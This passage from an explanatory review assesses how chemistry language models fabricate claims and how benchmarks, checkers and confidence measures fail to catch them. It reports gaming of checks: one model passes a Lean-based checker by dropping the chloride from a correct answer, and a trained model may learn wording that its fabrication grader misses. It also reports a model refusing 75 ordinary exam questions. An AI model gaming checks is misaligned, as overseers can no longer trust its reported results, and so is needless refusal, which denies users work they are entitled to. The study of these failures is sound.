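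Hugging Face's model card *Chem-R-Faithful* reports that the share of clean traces rose from 40.6% to 88.1%. The average task score also rose slightly, from 50.1 to 51.5. The training took about 27 hours on four NVIDIA H200 processors. More training alone is unlikely to explain the drop in fabrication, because the earlier reinforcement learning did not reduce it.

### More accurate, or more careful about what it claims?

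A model could reach a low fabrication rate by learning to describe molecules correctly, but also by making fewer checkable claims or choosing words the program doesn't recognise. The grounding term gives no reward to a trace with no true claims, so the model has a reason to make some, but the heavy penalty for a false claim still encourages caution.

The published rates suggest that Chem-R-Faithful did not stop making claims. About 12% of its traces contain a fabrication, which means at least 12 fabricated claims per 100 traces. If those make up 4.3% of all its claims, it must make at least about 275 claims per 100 traces, or nearly three per trace. A rougher calculation, which treats every claim as equally likely to be false, gives about 3.5 claims per trace for Chem-R and 2.9 for Chem-R-Faithful. Both estimates assume that the fabrication rate pools the claims from all traces. On these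 figures, Chem-R-Faithful may make somewhat fewer claims than Chem-R, but a drop of that size could not by itself reduce the share of false claims from 22.6% to 4.3%. The remaining claims must also have become more accurate, at least as judged by the program.

The researchers suggest a possible shortcut that makes this improvement less reassuring. The model may commit to a structure early and then list groups that it can read off that structure. Those claims would match the answer, and so would pass, even if the answer were wrong. The share of traces that contain the complete final answer rose from 14% to 22%, while the share of clean traces rose by 47 percentage points. Writing the whole answer early therefore can't account for most of the improvement, but the model might use partial drafts in the same way.

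The intervention results support the same conclusion. Corrupting the named groups turned 5.7% of Chem-R's answers wrong but only 1.8% of Chem-R-Faithful's. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different sets of answers, but it gives no sign that the model relied more on its verbal claims as they became more accurate. The new traces describe molecules better, but they may not explain any better how the model chose its answers.

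The same program supplied the rewards and measured the result. If the model learned to phrase doubtful claims in ways that the rules miss, the measured rate would fall without the model becoming more truthful. A separately written set of rules, or chemists reading whole traces, could test for this. Until somebody does, 4.3% is best read as the rate for the kinds of claim the model was trained not to fabricate.

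### Reasoning that builds the answer

Another approach is to make the trace produce the answer, so that the two cannot be inconsistent, as they were in the example from Magistral Small. In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026) designed a formal language in which each step either changes a molecule, for example by adding an atom or breaking a bond, or makes a claim about it, such as that it has 25 carbons. A checker, written mainly in the proof language Lean, accepts or rejects each step, and the final molecule is the answer. If the checker rejects a trace, the model can revise it up to eight times.

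They tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, on the same 3,300 descriptions that the study of fabrication had used.

| | Right molecule | Wrong molecule |
|---|---|---|
| Trace passed every check | 1,075 | 1,533 |
| Trace failed | 17 | 675 |

Traces that passed the check gave the right molecule 41% of the time, compared with 2.5% for traces that failed. Unlike in ordinary traces, the quality of the reasoning here helps predict whether the answer is right, though part of the difference arises because a rejected trace may stop before the molecule is complete. A failed check is a strong warning, but a pass is much weaker evidence, because the checker can confirm that the model carried out its steps correctly but not that they were the right steps for the description.

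Li and Bian give an example in which the model passed the checker by dropping a claim. The compound described was a salt containing chloride, and the model's first attempt was correct, but the checker rejected it because it consisted of two separate parts. The model then left out the chloride, along with its claim about how many chlorine atoms there should be. The checker accepted the revised trace, even though the answer was now wrong.

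More revisions improved the model's pass rate with the checker far more than its rate of finding the right molecule. Between the second and eighth revisions, the share of traces that passed rose from 67.3% to 79.0%, while the share of right answers rose from 31.1% to 33.1%. In retrosynthesis, passes rose from 57.4% to 88.2% and right answers from 20.4% to 20.8%. The last figure probably understates the model's accuracy, since it counts only the starting materials recorded in the test set as right, and a chemist can often make the same product from others.

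## What do tests of chemical correctness measure, and what do they miss?

MolLean's checker passed more wrong molecules than right ones. Other tests of chemical correctness also have gaps, so a high score means something different on each.

### Exam questions

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) introduced ChemBench, the best-known chemistry exam for language models. The researchers compiled 1,039 of its 2,788 questions by hand, many from university exams and question banks, and generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically, partly from chemical databases. At least two scientists other than its contributor reviewed each question. About 91% of the questions are multiple choice, so a model usually has to recognise a right answer rather than write one.

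For comparison, 19 chemists answered a subset of 236 questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, got nearly twice as many right as the best chemist. But 13 of the 16 chemists who described their experience were doctoral students, and only two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral job. The chemists also had to answer questions outside their specialities, and could use web search and other tools for only part of the test. The result shows that the model outperformed these chemists on questions from across chemistry, but not that it would outperform a specialist in the specialist's own field.

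The average also masks poor results on some topics. o1-preview was right only 22% of the time when asked how many signals a compound would show in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, a number that depends on the molecule's symmetry. The chemists saw a drawing of the compound, while the models got a SMILES string. The models' accuracy showed no relation to the molecules' complexity, which Mirza and colleagues take as a sign that the models may rely on similarity to their training data instead of reasoning about the structure.

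The researchers also asked several models to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. For some models, the ratings had no meaningful relation to whether the answers were right. On questions about the safety of compounds, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 1 for the one question it got right and 4 for the six it got wrong. Seven questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but newer models can be overconfident too. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the outcomes of real experiments, Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% of the chemistry questions right with an average confidence of 4.4 out of 5.

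Models have improved greatly since o1-preview, but their scores vary widely between exams. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.95 out of 60 on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, well above the gold-medal threshold but below the human winner's 57.1. The best result was 96.4% on ChemAbacus, a set of 800 questions that Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) describe in *onepot-Bench 0*. Each question gives the model a SMILES string and asks for a property that follows from the structure, such as the number of rings or the molecular weight.

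Harder exams give much lower scores. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 203 original problems, mostly in organic chemistry, that require several steps and have no answer options. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 27.8%, and human experts scored 36.3%. The problems often ask for a SMILES string, which must represent exactly the right molecule. In a separate set of simple questions, the models converted common names into SMILES correctly only 29–57% of the time, although most predicted properties well. Hu and colleagues conclude that handling SMILES is the main obstacle. However, all ten models date from 2025, and the ChemAbacus results suggest that newer ones are at least good at reading SMILES.

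The answer format can also make a large difference to scores. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) used 816 questions with short written answers. Models without reasoning got 3–7% right, while reasoning models got 50–57%. The weakness of the models without reasoning would have been harder to see in a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25% on average.

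Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 75 of the 800 ChemAbacus questions. Its score was 87.5% when refusals counted as errors, and 96.4% when Claude Opus 5 answered those questions instead. Neither figure measures the share of questions on which Fable 5 produced a false claim.

### Structure checks

RDKit's validity check reliably rules out unclosed rings, carbons with five bonds, and aromatic rings to which it cannot assign double bonds. But it doesn't test whether the molecule answers the question, so a model that always answers `CCO` (ethanol) scores 100%.

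Developers can guard against this by also counting how many different molecules a model generates, but a useless model can pass that check too. Suppose three models each receive 100 requests, each for a different molecule.

| Model | Valid answers | Different valid molecules | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers ethanol | 100 | 1 | At most 1 |
| Answers with a carbon chain, one atom longer each time | 100 | 100 | Very few |
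| Gives 70 right molecules and 30 unreadable strings | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The third model is the only useful one, but it has the lowest validity. The fine-tuned Magistral Small's 97.4% validity is more informative than the ethanol model's score because the tasks were varied and other measures also improved, but the percentage alone would not show that.

A developer can even get perfect validity by changing the notation. Kumar and colleagues mention SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES whose grammar guarantees a valid molecule. A program that joined SELFIES symbols at random would pass a validity check without containing any knowledge of chemistry.

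RDKit can also reject a real substance because of how its structure is written. Ammonia borane is a stable solid, but RDKit rejects the string `[NH3][BH3]` because it gives an uncharged nitrogen four bonds. It accepts `[NH3+][BH3-]`, which represents the same compound.

When a question has one right answer, comparing canonical SMILES strings is a much stronger test. It checks which atoms are present, how they connect and, if both strings specify it, the stereochemistry. Chemists sometimes also need the positions of the atoms. In a test described in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra successfully built 85.0% of 300 molecules and Claude Opus 5.5 built 63.7%.

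| Reason for failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong elements or numbers of atoms | 9 | 29 |
| Wrong connections between atoms | 3 | 19 |
| Wrong stereochemistry | 9 | 13 |
| Groups around an atom badly misplaced | 21 | 45 |
| Other | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 109 |

Wrong atoms or connections account for fewer than half of each model's failures, so a test that checked only for these errors would have made both models look considerably better.

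### Description checks

Traditional checks of a prose description measure how closely it resembles a reference description. Cook and Masala scored three models on six such measures and got broadly similar results for all three, although the models made very different chemical errors. These measures can miss such errors because a description that wrongly calls aspirin a ketone may share most of its words with a correct one.

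Cook and Masala's framework scores the language separately from its RDKit and DrugBank checks. The RDKit check covers 21 functional groups, ring sizes and several calculated properties, and also records features that the description leaves out.

The main part of the language score is:

grammar score = 1 − (errors/words)/0.05, or 0 if the result is negative

A 100-word description with two grammatical errors scores 0.6 for grammar, and one with five scores 0. Grammar software often mistakes chemical terms for errors, so an accurate and detailed description can lose points. This may be why TxGemma scored lower than LLaMA on acetic acid even though it was the only model that identified the compound correctly. The third model, MolT5, wrongly called acetic acid a ketone and a methyl ester, but its description still scored 0.783 for grammar.

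MolT5 is a small model built to translate between molecules and text, but when prompted about logP, it gave a value in only 36 of 37,884 outputs. LLaMA gave one in 57.6% of its outputs. TxGemma did so much more often than LLaMA, but its average error was hardly smaller (2.56, compared with 2.68).

The framework is better at exposing individual errors than at ranking models. Cook and Masala give no overall rate of false structural claims for each model. Mistakes in extracting claims also carry over into the verdicts, as in other automatic checks of scientific prose. The program can match names of functional groups that differ by up to three single-letter edits, to allow for variant spellings. This looks risky because "amine" and "amide" are different groups whose names differ by one letter, and Cook and Masala do not explain how the program distinguishes them.

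### Route checks

Most tests of retrosynthesis accept only the starting materials in a known route, so they mark good alternatives as wrong. In *Atom-anchored LLMs speak Chemistry* (2025), chemists judged 63 bonds or positions where a model proposed to take apart five published molecules that the chemists had made. They considered 77.8% of the proposals feasible, but only 25.4% matched what they had done in the laboratory. Counting only matches would have rejected about two-thirds of the feasible proposals.

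The same method counts a sound alternative and a reaction that would fail as equally wrong. To separate them, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), at XtalPi, had chemists inspect each system's first proposal for 350 molecules from industrial projects. Their report, *SureRoute*, named after the company's own system, classes a proposal as a "chemical hallucination" if another part of the molecule would compete for the reaction or if the reaction has no plausible mechanism. The comparison included seven single-step models, specialised programs that work back one reaction at a time.

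| Method | First proposal matches the reference | First proposal is a chemical hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Seven single-step models | 30.3–33.1% | 14.3–19.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 18.9% |
| SureRoute | 74.3% | 4.6% |

GPT-5.5 matched the reference about as often as the single-step models did, but it proposed more reactions that the chemists rejected.

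One target has a carboxylic acid beside an ether on a benzene ring. The single-step models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek all proposed making the ether by joining 5-bromosalicylic acid to a benzyl bromide. Both reactants are valid molecules and the atoms balance. But the salicylic acid has two groups that can react, and the base needed for the reaction activates the carboxylic acid first, so the main product would be an ester instead of the ether. The published route forms the ether first and ends by converting an ester into the free acid. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed oxidising an aldehyde to the acid, which avoids the problem but counts as a miss because it differs from the reference.

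SureRoute begins by collecting up to ten proposals from each of several single-step models. It gives each proposal a score by adding up 1/(k + rank) over the models that made it, where k is a constant. If k were 60, a proposal that one model ranked first and another ranked third would score 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.032, about twice as much as one that a single model ranked first. A rule-based program called ChemHarness then looks for competing groups, implausible mechanisms and similar published reactions. SureRoute sorts the proposals by four criteria, using each one only to order those that the earlier criteria leave equal:

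1. A published reaction that makes the exact target comes first.
2. Proposals without competing groups come before those with them.
3. Proposals with closer precedents come before those with weaker ones.
4. The combined score settles what remains.

A proposal with a competing group cannot rank above one without, however confident the models are, unless the lower-ranked proposal is a published route to the same target. Combining the models' proposals without ChemHarness matched the reference for 53.1% of targets, so the rest of the system added about 21 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from looking up known answers. Zhou and colleagues say they excluded literature matches from the comparison "when needed", but they don't say how often they did so.

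A larger concern is that XtalPi's chemists judged XtalPi's own system. The report does not say whether they knew which method had made each proposal, or how often two chemists agreed. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues sorted every method's proposals using only ChemHarness's warnings, and the hallucination rate fell from 27.4% to 0.9% for GPT-5.5 and from 18.9% to 0.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. They say these rates count hallucinations that ChemHarness can detect. Yet the rates before sorting are identical to the chemists' rates for all 11 methods. Either the chemists' totals happened to match ChemHarness's every time, or its warnings influenced their verdicts. The near-zero rates mainly show that sorting by a program's warnings removes most of the proposals that the program warns about.

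The report also gives a reason to suspect that some warnings are false alarms. Sorting by warnings alone reduced SureRoute's own "hallucination" rate from 4.6% (16 targets) to zero, so all 16 targets had an alternative without a warning. SureRoute's rules allow only a published reaction for the exact target to rank above such an alternative. If the system followed those rules, the 16 "hallucinations" were reactions that someone had already carried out.

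### Laboratory results

Few studies test a model's routes by running them. *ReTRACE* (2026) describes a trial that counted a route as successful only if chemists isolated the product and confirmed its structure. But it covered only two molecules, and the chemists could revise the routes before running them. Kumar and colleagues describe a different kind of experiment with Chemma, a language model fine-tuned on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. Working with chemists and an optimisation program, Chemma helped find a suitable solvent and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) for a previously unreported reaction within 15 runs. The yield was 67%. This is good evidence about the combination, but it doesn't show what the model would have achieved alone.

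Other tests replace the laboratory with a simulation or old data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did both in *Crucible*, a set of 1,078 tasks for models that can use chemical software. The best of 14 models scored 0.545 out of 1. The model that ranked twelfth overall did best at choosing successive experiments to improve a result, so the overall ranking would be a poor guide for a chemist who wanted help with that task.

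Unpublished results allow a larger test without new experiments, and the answers are not in the models' training data. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko work at onepot AI, a company that runs an automated laboratory. They selected 640 of its reactions, half of which had worked, with 80 from each of eight types. The models had to use the starting materials, target and conditions to predict whether each reaction had worked.

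Claude Opus 5 did best, with 65% right on average, where guessing would get 50%. It scored up to 95.9% on the questions about structure. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 52% right. More reasoning did not help. Opus 5's score fell from 65% at the lowest reasoning setting to 62% at the highest. In another test with 95 pairs of reactions, no model was significantly better than chance at choosing which of two catalysts had worked.

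Most models outside the Claude family predicted success too often. For one reaction type, Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored exactly 50% at every setting, the score they would get by always predicting success. The literature may have encouraged this bias. Kumar and colleagues point out that collections of reactions from patents contain few failures.

A simple statistical model scored 76%, beating every language model on seven of the eight reaction types. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko trained it on the company's own data, which included information about this laboratory that the language models lacked. The comparison therefore does not show that simple statistical models are better at chemistry in general, but a laboratory with its own records could reasonably try one first.

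Van Herck, Gil and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on such records in *Assessment of fine-tuned large language models for real-world chemistry and material science*. Research groups from many institutions contributed 22 datasets, on subjects from polymers to gas sensors. The researchers fine-tuned three small language models on each dataset and compared them with two standard machine-learning methods. The basic task was a yes-or-no question, usually whether a value was above the middle of the range. In more than 80% of the case studies, the best language model did better than the standard methods.

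Judging whether a property of a compound is high or low is much easier than answering the questions chemists often ask an assistant. For melting points, the best fine-tuned model was right 69% of the time, while GPT-3.5, a general model without this training, was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Neither result shows that a model could give a melting point to within a few degrees.

The study also tested the models' predictions against existing results that the researchers had kept out of training, not against new laboratory experiments, and several of the data sets came from computer simulations. Some successes may depend on superficial patterns in the data. A fine-tuned model was 95% accurate at classifying proteins by their tendency to separate into droplets. When the researchers shuffled the amino acids in each protein, a model trained on the shuffled sequences still reached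 86%. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on which amino acids a protein contained, and little on their order.

### Leakage and scaffold splits

A test overestimates a model's ability if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called leakage. In the simplest case, the training data includes the test questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, came out in February 2026, months after the 2025 Chemistry Olympiad, so its training data may have included the problems and solutions.

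ChemBench's files include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that developers can use to find the files and exclude them from training data. This works only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't keep out other copies of the exams and databases the questions came from. Keeping the answers secret is safer. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) describes a test based on 240 experiments in making solid materials. Three of its seven target materials had never appeared in any experimental report, and the researchers did not disclose what they were.

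Leakage can also occur when no test molecule appears in the training data. Chemists often make molecules in series, changing one small group at a time. Suppose a data set consists of series of ten, and a researcher randomly assigns 90% of the molecules to the training set and the rest to the test set. The chance that all nine relatives of a test molecule are also in the test set is about 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. Almost every test molecule therefore has a close relative in the training set, and a model can copy that relative's answer.

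A scaffold split, like the one in the study of Magistral Small, prevents this by keeping molecules with the same core on the same side of the split. To find the core, a program removes the side groups and leaves the rings and the chains that link them. A model usually scores lower on this test than on a random split, but the score is a better guide to how the model will handle unfamiliar compounds.

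Splitting data by scaffold has limits. Replacing one carbon in a benzene ring with nitrogen gives pyridine, which counts as a different scaffold even though a model can represent the two rings very similarly. Molecules without rings have no scaffold, so they have to be split by some other rule. A scaffold split also doesn't control what was in the base model's pretraining data. For reactions, Kumar and colleagues recommend also testing on reaction types, time periods and laboratories that were absent from the training data.

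### Sampling error

Even with a fair test, a score depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. Suppose a model gives 97 valid molecules in 100 attempts. The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval is:

0.97 ± 1.96 · √(0.97 · 0.03/100) = 0.97 ± 0.033

If a model succeeds in 97 of 100 attempts, the standard approximate formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 93.7% to 100.3%. The upper limit is impossible because the formula works badly near 0% and 100%. An exact method finds the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result, and gives an interval of 91.5% to 99.4%. At a true rate of 91.5%, a model would get 97 or more right in only 2.5% of such tests, and at 99.4%, it would get 97 or fewer right in only 2.5% of them. The model might therefore fail as often as once in 12 attempts or as rarely as once in 160. With 970 successes in 1,000 attempts, the exact interval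 would narrow to about 96–98%.

For a perfect score on n questions, the lower end of the interval is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.025.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 out of 2 | 16–100% |
| 5 out of 5 | 48–100% |
| 100 out of 100 | 96–100% |

Even if both molecules in ReTRACE's laboratory trial had been complete successes, the true success rate could still be as low as 16%. Some of Van Herck and colleagues' tests were nearly as small. Their data on whether a synthesis of a porous material would succeed covered 25 sets of conditions, 20 of which they used for training. That left at most five for testing, so the reported average accuracy of 89% is very uncertain.

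Sampling error also affects rankings. *BEAKER* (2026) tested models for automated chemistry laboratories, redrawing the tasks at random 10,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 59.2 and GPT-5.4 second with 57.2, but GPT-5.4's plausible ranks ran from first to fourth. Their lead over Intern-S1-Pro, a model specialised in science, is much more secure, since that model scored 44.0 and its plausible ranks ran from 14th to 19th.

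The number of answers can make a test look larger than it is. Cook and Masala's 37,884 outputs per model for logP came from 451 compounds, each described under 84 settings. If a model makes an error on a compound, it may repeat that error under all 84 settings. A confidence interval that treated every output as independent would be far too narrow.

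## Can the model or its user tell when a claim is false?

A test score describes a model's average accuracy, but a chemist usually has to decide whether to act on a single answer. The model's confidence could help if it were reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Where it isn't, the user has to notice the false claim without that help.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two models each predict whether 100 reactions will work, and both are right 50 times.

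| Model | Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| A | 70% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| B | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence, so a chemist can't use that confidence to choose between answers. Model A is overconfident in both groups, but a chemist who used only its 90% answers would be right four times out of five. A developer could also correct Model A's confidence figures without retraining it, by replacing 90% with 80% and 70% with 20%.

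*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* uses two measures that help separate these qualities. The first, ROC AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.80 for Model A and 0.50 for Model B, and the correction changes neither. The second, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Model B scores 0.25, while Model A scores 0.29 before the correction and 0.16 after it.

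The simplest way to obtain a confidence is to ask the model for a number, though in ChemBench the numbers from some models had no meaningful relation to whether they were right. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and subtract the model's internal score for "False" from its score for "True". A formula turns the difference, z, into a probability:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

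With α = 1 and β = 0, a difference of 2 gives a confidence of 88%. If answers with that difference are right only 62% of the time, α = 0.5 and β = −0.5 would give the correct confidence. Developers choose α and β by fitting the formula to questions with known answers, so the fitted values may not work for other kinds of question.

### Asking the same question several times

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer on each attempt. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used in a 2024 *Nature* paper to detect such guesses, measures this spread. The user collects several answers to one question, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and calculates:

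entropy = −Σ p · ln p

Here p is the share of answers in each group. An entropy of zero means that every answer had the same meaning. The next table shows three invented sets of ten answers to the question "Which compound does `CC(=O)Oc1ccc(cc1)C(=O)O` represent?" The right answer is 4-acetoxybenzoic acid, an isomer of aspirin.

| Ten answers | Groups | Entropy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
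| "4-acetoxybenzoic acid" (6), "p-acetoxybenzoic acid" (4) | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| "Aspirin" (6), "acetylsalicylic acid" (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Aspirin" (4), "4-acetoxybenzoic acid" (3), "3-acetoxybenzoic acid" (2), "methyl salicylate" (1) | 4 | 1.28 | 3 |

Grouping matters because a model can consistently give the same compound under different names. If each wording counted separately, the first two rows would have an entropy of 0.67. Grouping is easier in chemistry when the answers are SMILES strings, because RDKit can group them exactly by converting them to canonical form.

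The method correctly flags the third row as doubtful, but it gives the second row, where every answer is wrong, the best possible score. Any check that relies on agreement between a model's answers can miss an error the model repeats. A model could plausibly repeat this error, since aspirin is much more common in chemical writing than its isomer.

Comparing different models can catch some repeated errors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a check of 69,557 citations from ten commercial models. Accuracy was 16.5% without filtering and 95.6% for citations that at least three models gave. Agreement is strong evidence that a citation is real because several models are unlikely to invent the same title independently. It is probably weaker evidence for a melting point or a reaction, because models trained on similar text may have learned the same mistake.

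### Consistent and inconsistent errors

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models on eight sets of questions and found that the balance between repeated errors and guesses varies greatly between tests. The models are fairly old, and the newest is Llama 3. The researchers gave each model several versions of each multiple-choice question, for instance with the options reordered, and counted the questions on which its answer changed at least once. The table shows some of the results for TruthfulQA and for Med-HALT, a medical test.

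| Model | TruthfulQA: right | TruthfulQA: answer changed | Med-HALT: right | Med-HALT: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.0% | 52.3% |
| OPT-30B | 22.6% | 23.4% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% | 21.8% | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% | 17.1% | 34.6% | 31.0% |

Overall accuracy on Med-HALT varied little between versions, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point for each of these models. The questions a model newly got right roughly balanced those it newly got wrong. Judged by accuracy alone, the two Llama models would seem equally reliable on medical questions, although one changed its answer about twice as often as the other.

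Ganesh and colleagues call an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the question both produce it at least 80% of the time, so roughly nine in ten versions must give that answer. By this standard, models that scored 25–30% on the two tests were consistently right on only 15–20% of the questions, so part of their score was luck. Most errors on TruthfulQA were consistent, as expected from a test built around popular misconceptions. Med-HALT produced many more inconsistent errors.

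When asked how to treat a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer with the order of the options, which would alert a doctor who asked again with the options reordered. But the Instruct version always chose tetracycline, an antibiotic with known risks in pregnancy.

The researchers then used three of the collections to test four simple methods of detecting hallucinations from a model's uncertainty. For each model, they compared the average detection scores of right and wrong answers, then those of consistent and inconsistent answers. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of method and collection, but between right and wrong answers in only six, none of them on TruthfulQA.

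Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such methods detect consistency rather than correctness. That is a little too strong, because half of the comparisons showed a difference between right and wrong answers, but it fits the aspirin example. The experiment also left out newer detection methods and free-text answers, which are what most chemists would use an assistant for.

### Answering despite a warning signal

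Some models answer a question even when their internal activity contains a signal that it is unanswerable. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). They took 1,000 questions from each of three collections that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, and others come with documents that leave out a necessary fact.

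Before a model writes its first token, it scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". If this margin is positive, the model favours answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which made the leading answer token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstention token (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

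The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones to some extent. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Developers have had little reason to correct this because the usual grading gives no credit for abstaining.

Nguyen and colleagues investigated which parts of a model control its decision to answer or abstain. They attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward block, and looked for gates that resisted pressure to open or close. Only about 5% of the parts mattered in a typical model. Those that favour answering act in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

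That account is probably incomplete. If the later parts were merely too weak, strengthening them should make the models abstain more. Yet amplifying those parts by a factor of up to 1,000 barely changed how many unanswerable questions the models answered. By contrast, amplifying the earlier parts tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

The circuit was more useful as a source of information. A small additional network that used the circuit's activity to choose between answering and abstaining was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin, with 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. It therefore avoided false answers without simply refusing more often.

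This kind of signal may not help with many chemical errors. A question about the melting point of an obscure intermediate is answerable, even if the value never appeared in the model's training data. If a model reads the string for 4-acetoxybenzoic acid as aspirin, there is no obvious reason for the signal to show that anything is missing.

### Learning to withhold answers

A developer can train the model to abstain, or leave it unchanged and train a second model to decide which of its answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares the two approaches on Qwen3-14B, without search or extended reasoning. The first approach used reinforcement learning to reward right answers and penalise wrong ones according to the confidence the user required. Twelve training runs across four designs produced no consistent improvement.

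For the second approach, Qwen answered 2,000 general-knowledge questions four times each, giving 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. A separate LoRA adapter learned to predict the mark from the question and answer alone. The system then showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right exceeded the user's threshold. The baseline used the original model's true-or-false score, which had also been calibrated.

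The table converts the reported rates into numbers per 100 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The numbers are averages for thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| Who judges the answers | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 15.6 | 4.6 | 79.8 |
| The trained selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 69.1 |

The selector let through about 11 more right answers per 100 questions with no increase in wrong ones, but it left more than two-thirds of the questions unanswered. Any system that withholds answers will discard some right ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, training on "I don't know" prevented about five wrong answers for every right one it lost. That would be a good trade-off for a chemist planning a week's work, but less good for one who wants ideas and will check them all anyway.

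The selector did much worse on NQ-Open, a second collection of factual questions. It still beat the original model's confidence, but a system that never answered would have scored higher. The selector's calibration came from TriviaQA and evidently did not transfer well. A chemistry assistant calibrated on common reactions could have the same problem when asked about unusual ones, so a laboratory would do well to check the confidence figures against its own results.

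### What users notice

In a French experiment, Bastien Le Guellec and colleagues gave 41 doctors an AI assistant for diagnosing brain MRI scans. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to suggest "neurocadmiumatosis", a disease that does not exist, as the most likely diagnosis. The doctors had to judge this answer with no warning from the model. Yamashita (2026) describes the results of their paper, *Hallucination by proxy in LLM-assisted differential diagnosis*, in the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS.

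Eighteen of the doctors (44%) added the invented disease to their own list of possible diagnoses, but 15 of the 18 still ranked the correct diagnosis first and the invented one second or third. Their median confidence in the invented diagnosis was 37%, compared with 80% for their first choice.

Of the 26 doctors with six months or less of training in neuroradiology, 18 included the disease in their lists, while none of the 15 with more training did. Because the second group was small, its result is compatible with a true rate as high as 22%. The more experienced doctors may also have differed in ways besides training. Even so, the result is consistent with the concern about the raters in Malikussaid and Nuha's study, most of whom worked in fields other than running reactions.

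Diagnostic accuracy rose from 52% to 61% with the assistant despite the planted error, and it rose about as much among doctors who accepted the planted disease as among those who rejected it. A tool can therefore improve people's decisions on average while putting false ideas into their notes, which makes the false ideas harder to notice from results alone.

Tone also seems to influence users' trust. In a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more readily the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). If chemists respond the same way, the more assertive wording of some scientific models could have a similar effect.

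Liao and Sundar found that offering ways to verify an answer may restore some scepticism, but people have to use them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave chatbot users access to fact-checking tools, but many still relied on the chatbot's answers. Some people always checked and others never did, so the decision depended largely on the person. A warm tone made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers. Users who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but this may be because careful people are more likely to consult them.

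None of these experiments tested a specialised chemistry model. A chemist might be better than the inexperienced doctors at rejecting an invented reaction, but perhaps only in a familiar area. The doctors could also check claims more easily, since searching for a disease's name takes seconds, whereas checking a doubtful reaction may require an experiment.

### Invented references in published papers

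Invented references offer a way to measure how often users miss false claims in practice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers looked only for titles that do not exist. Their search narrowed the list of suspects in stages:

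| Stage | References still without a match |
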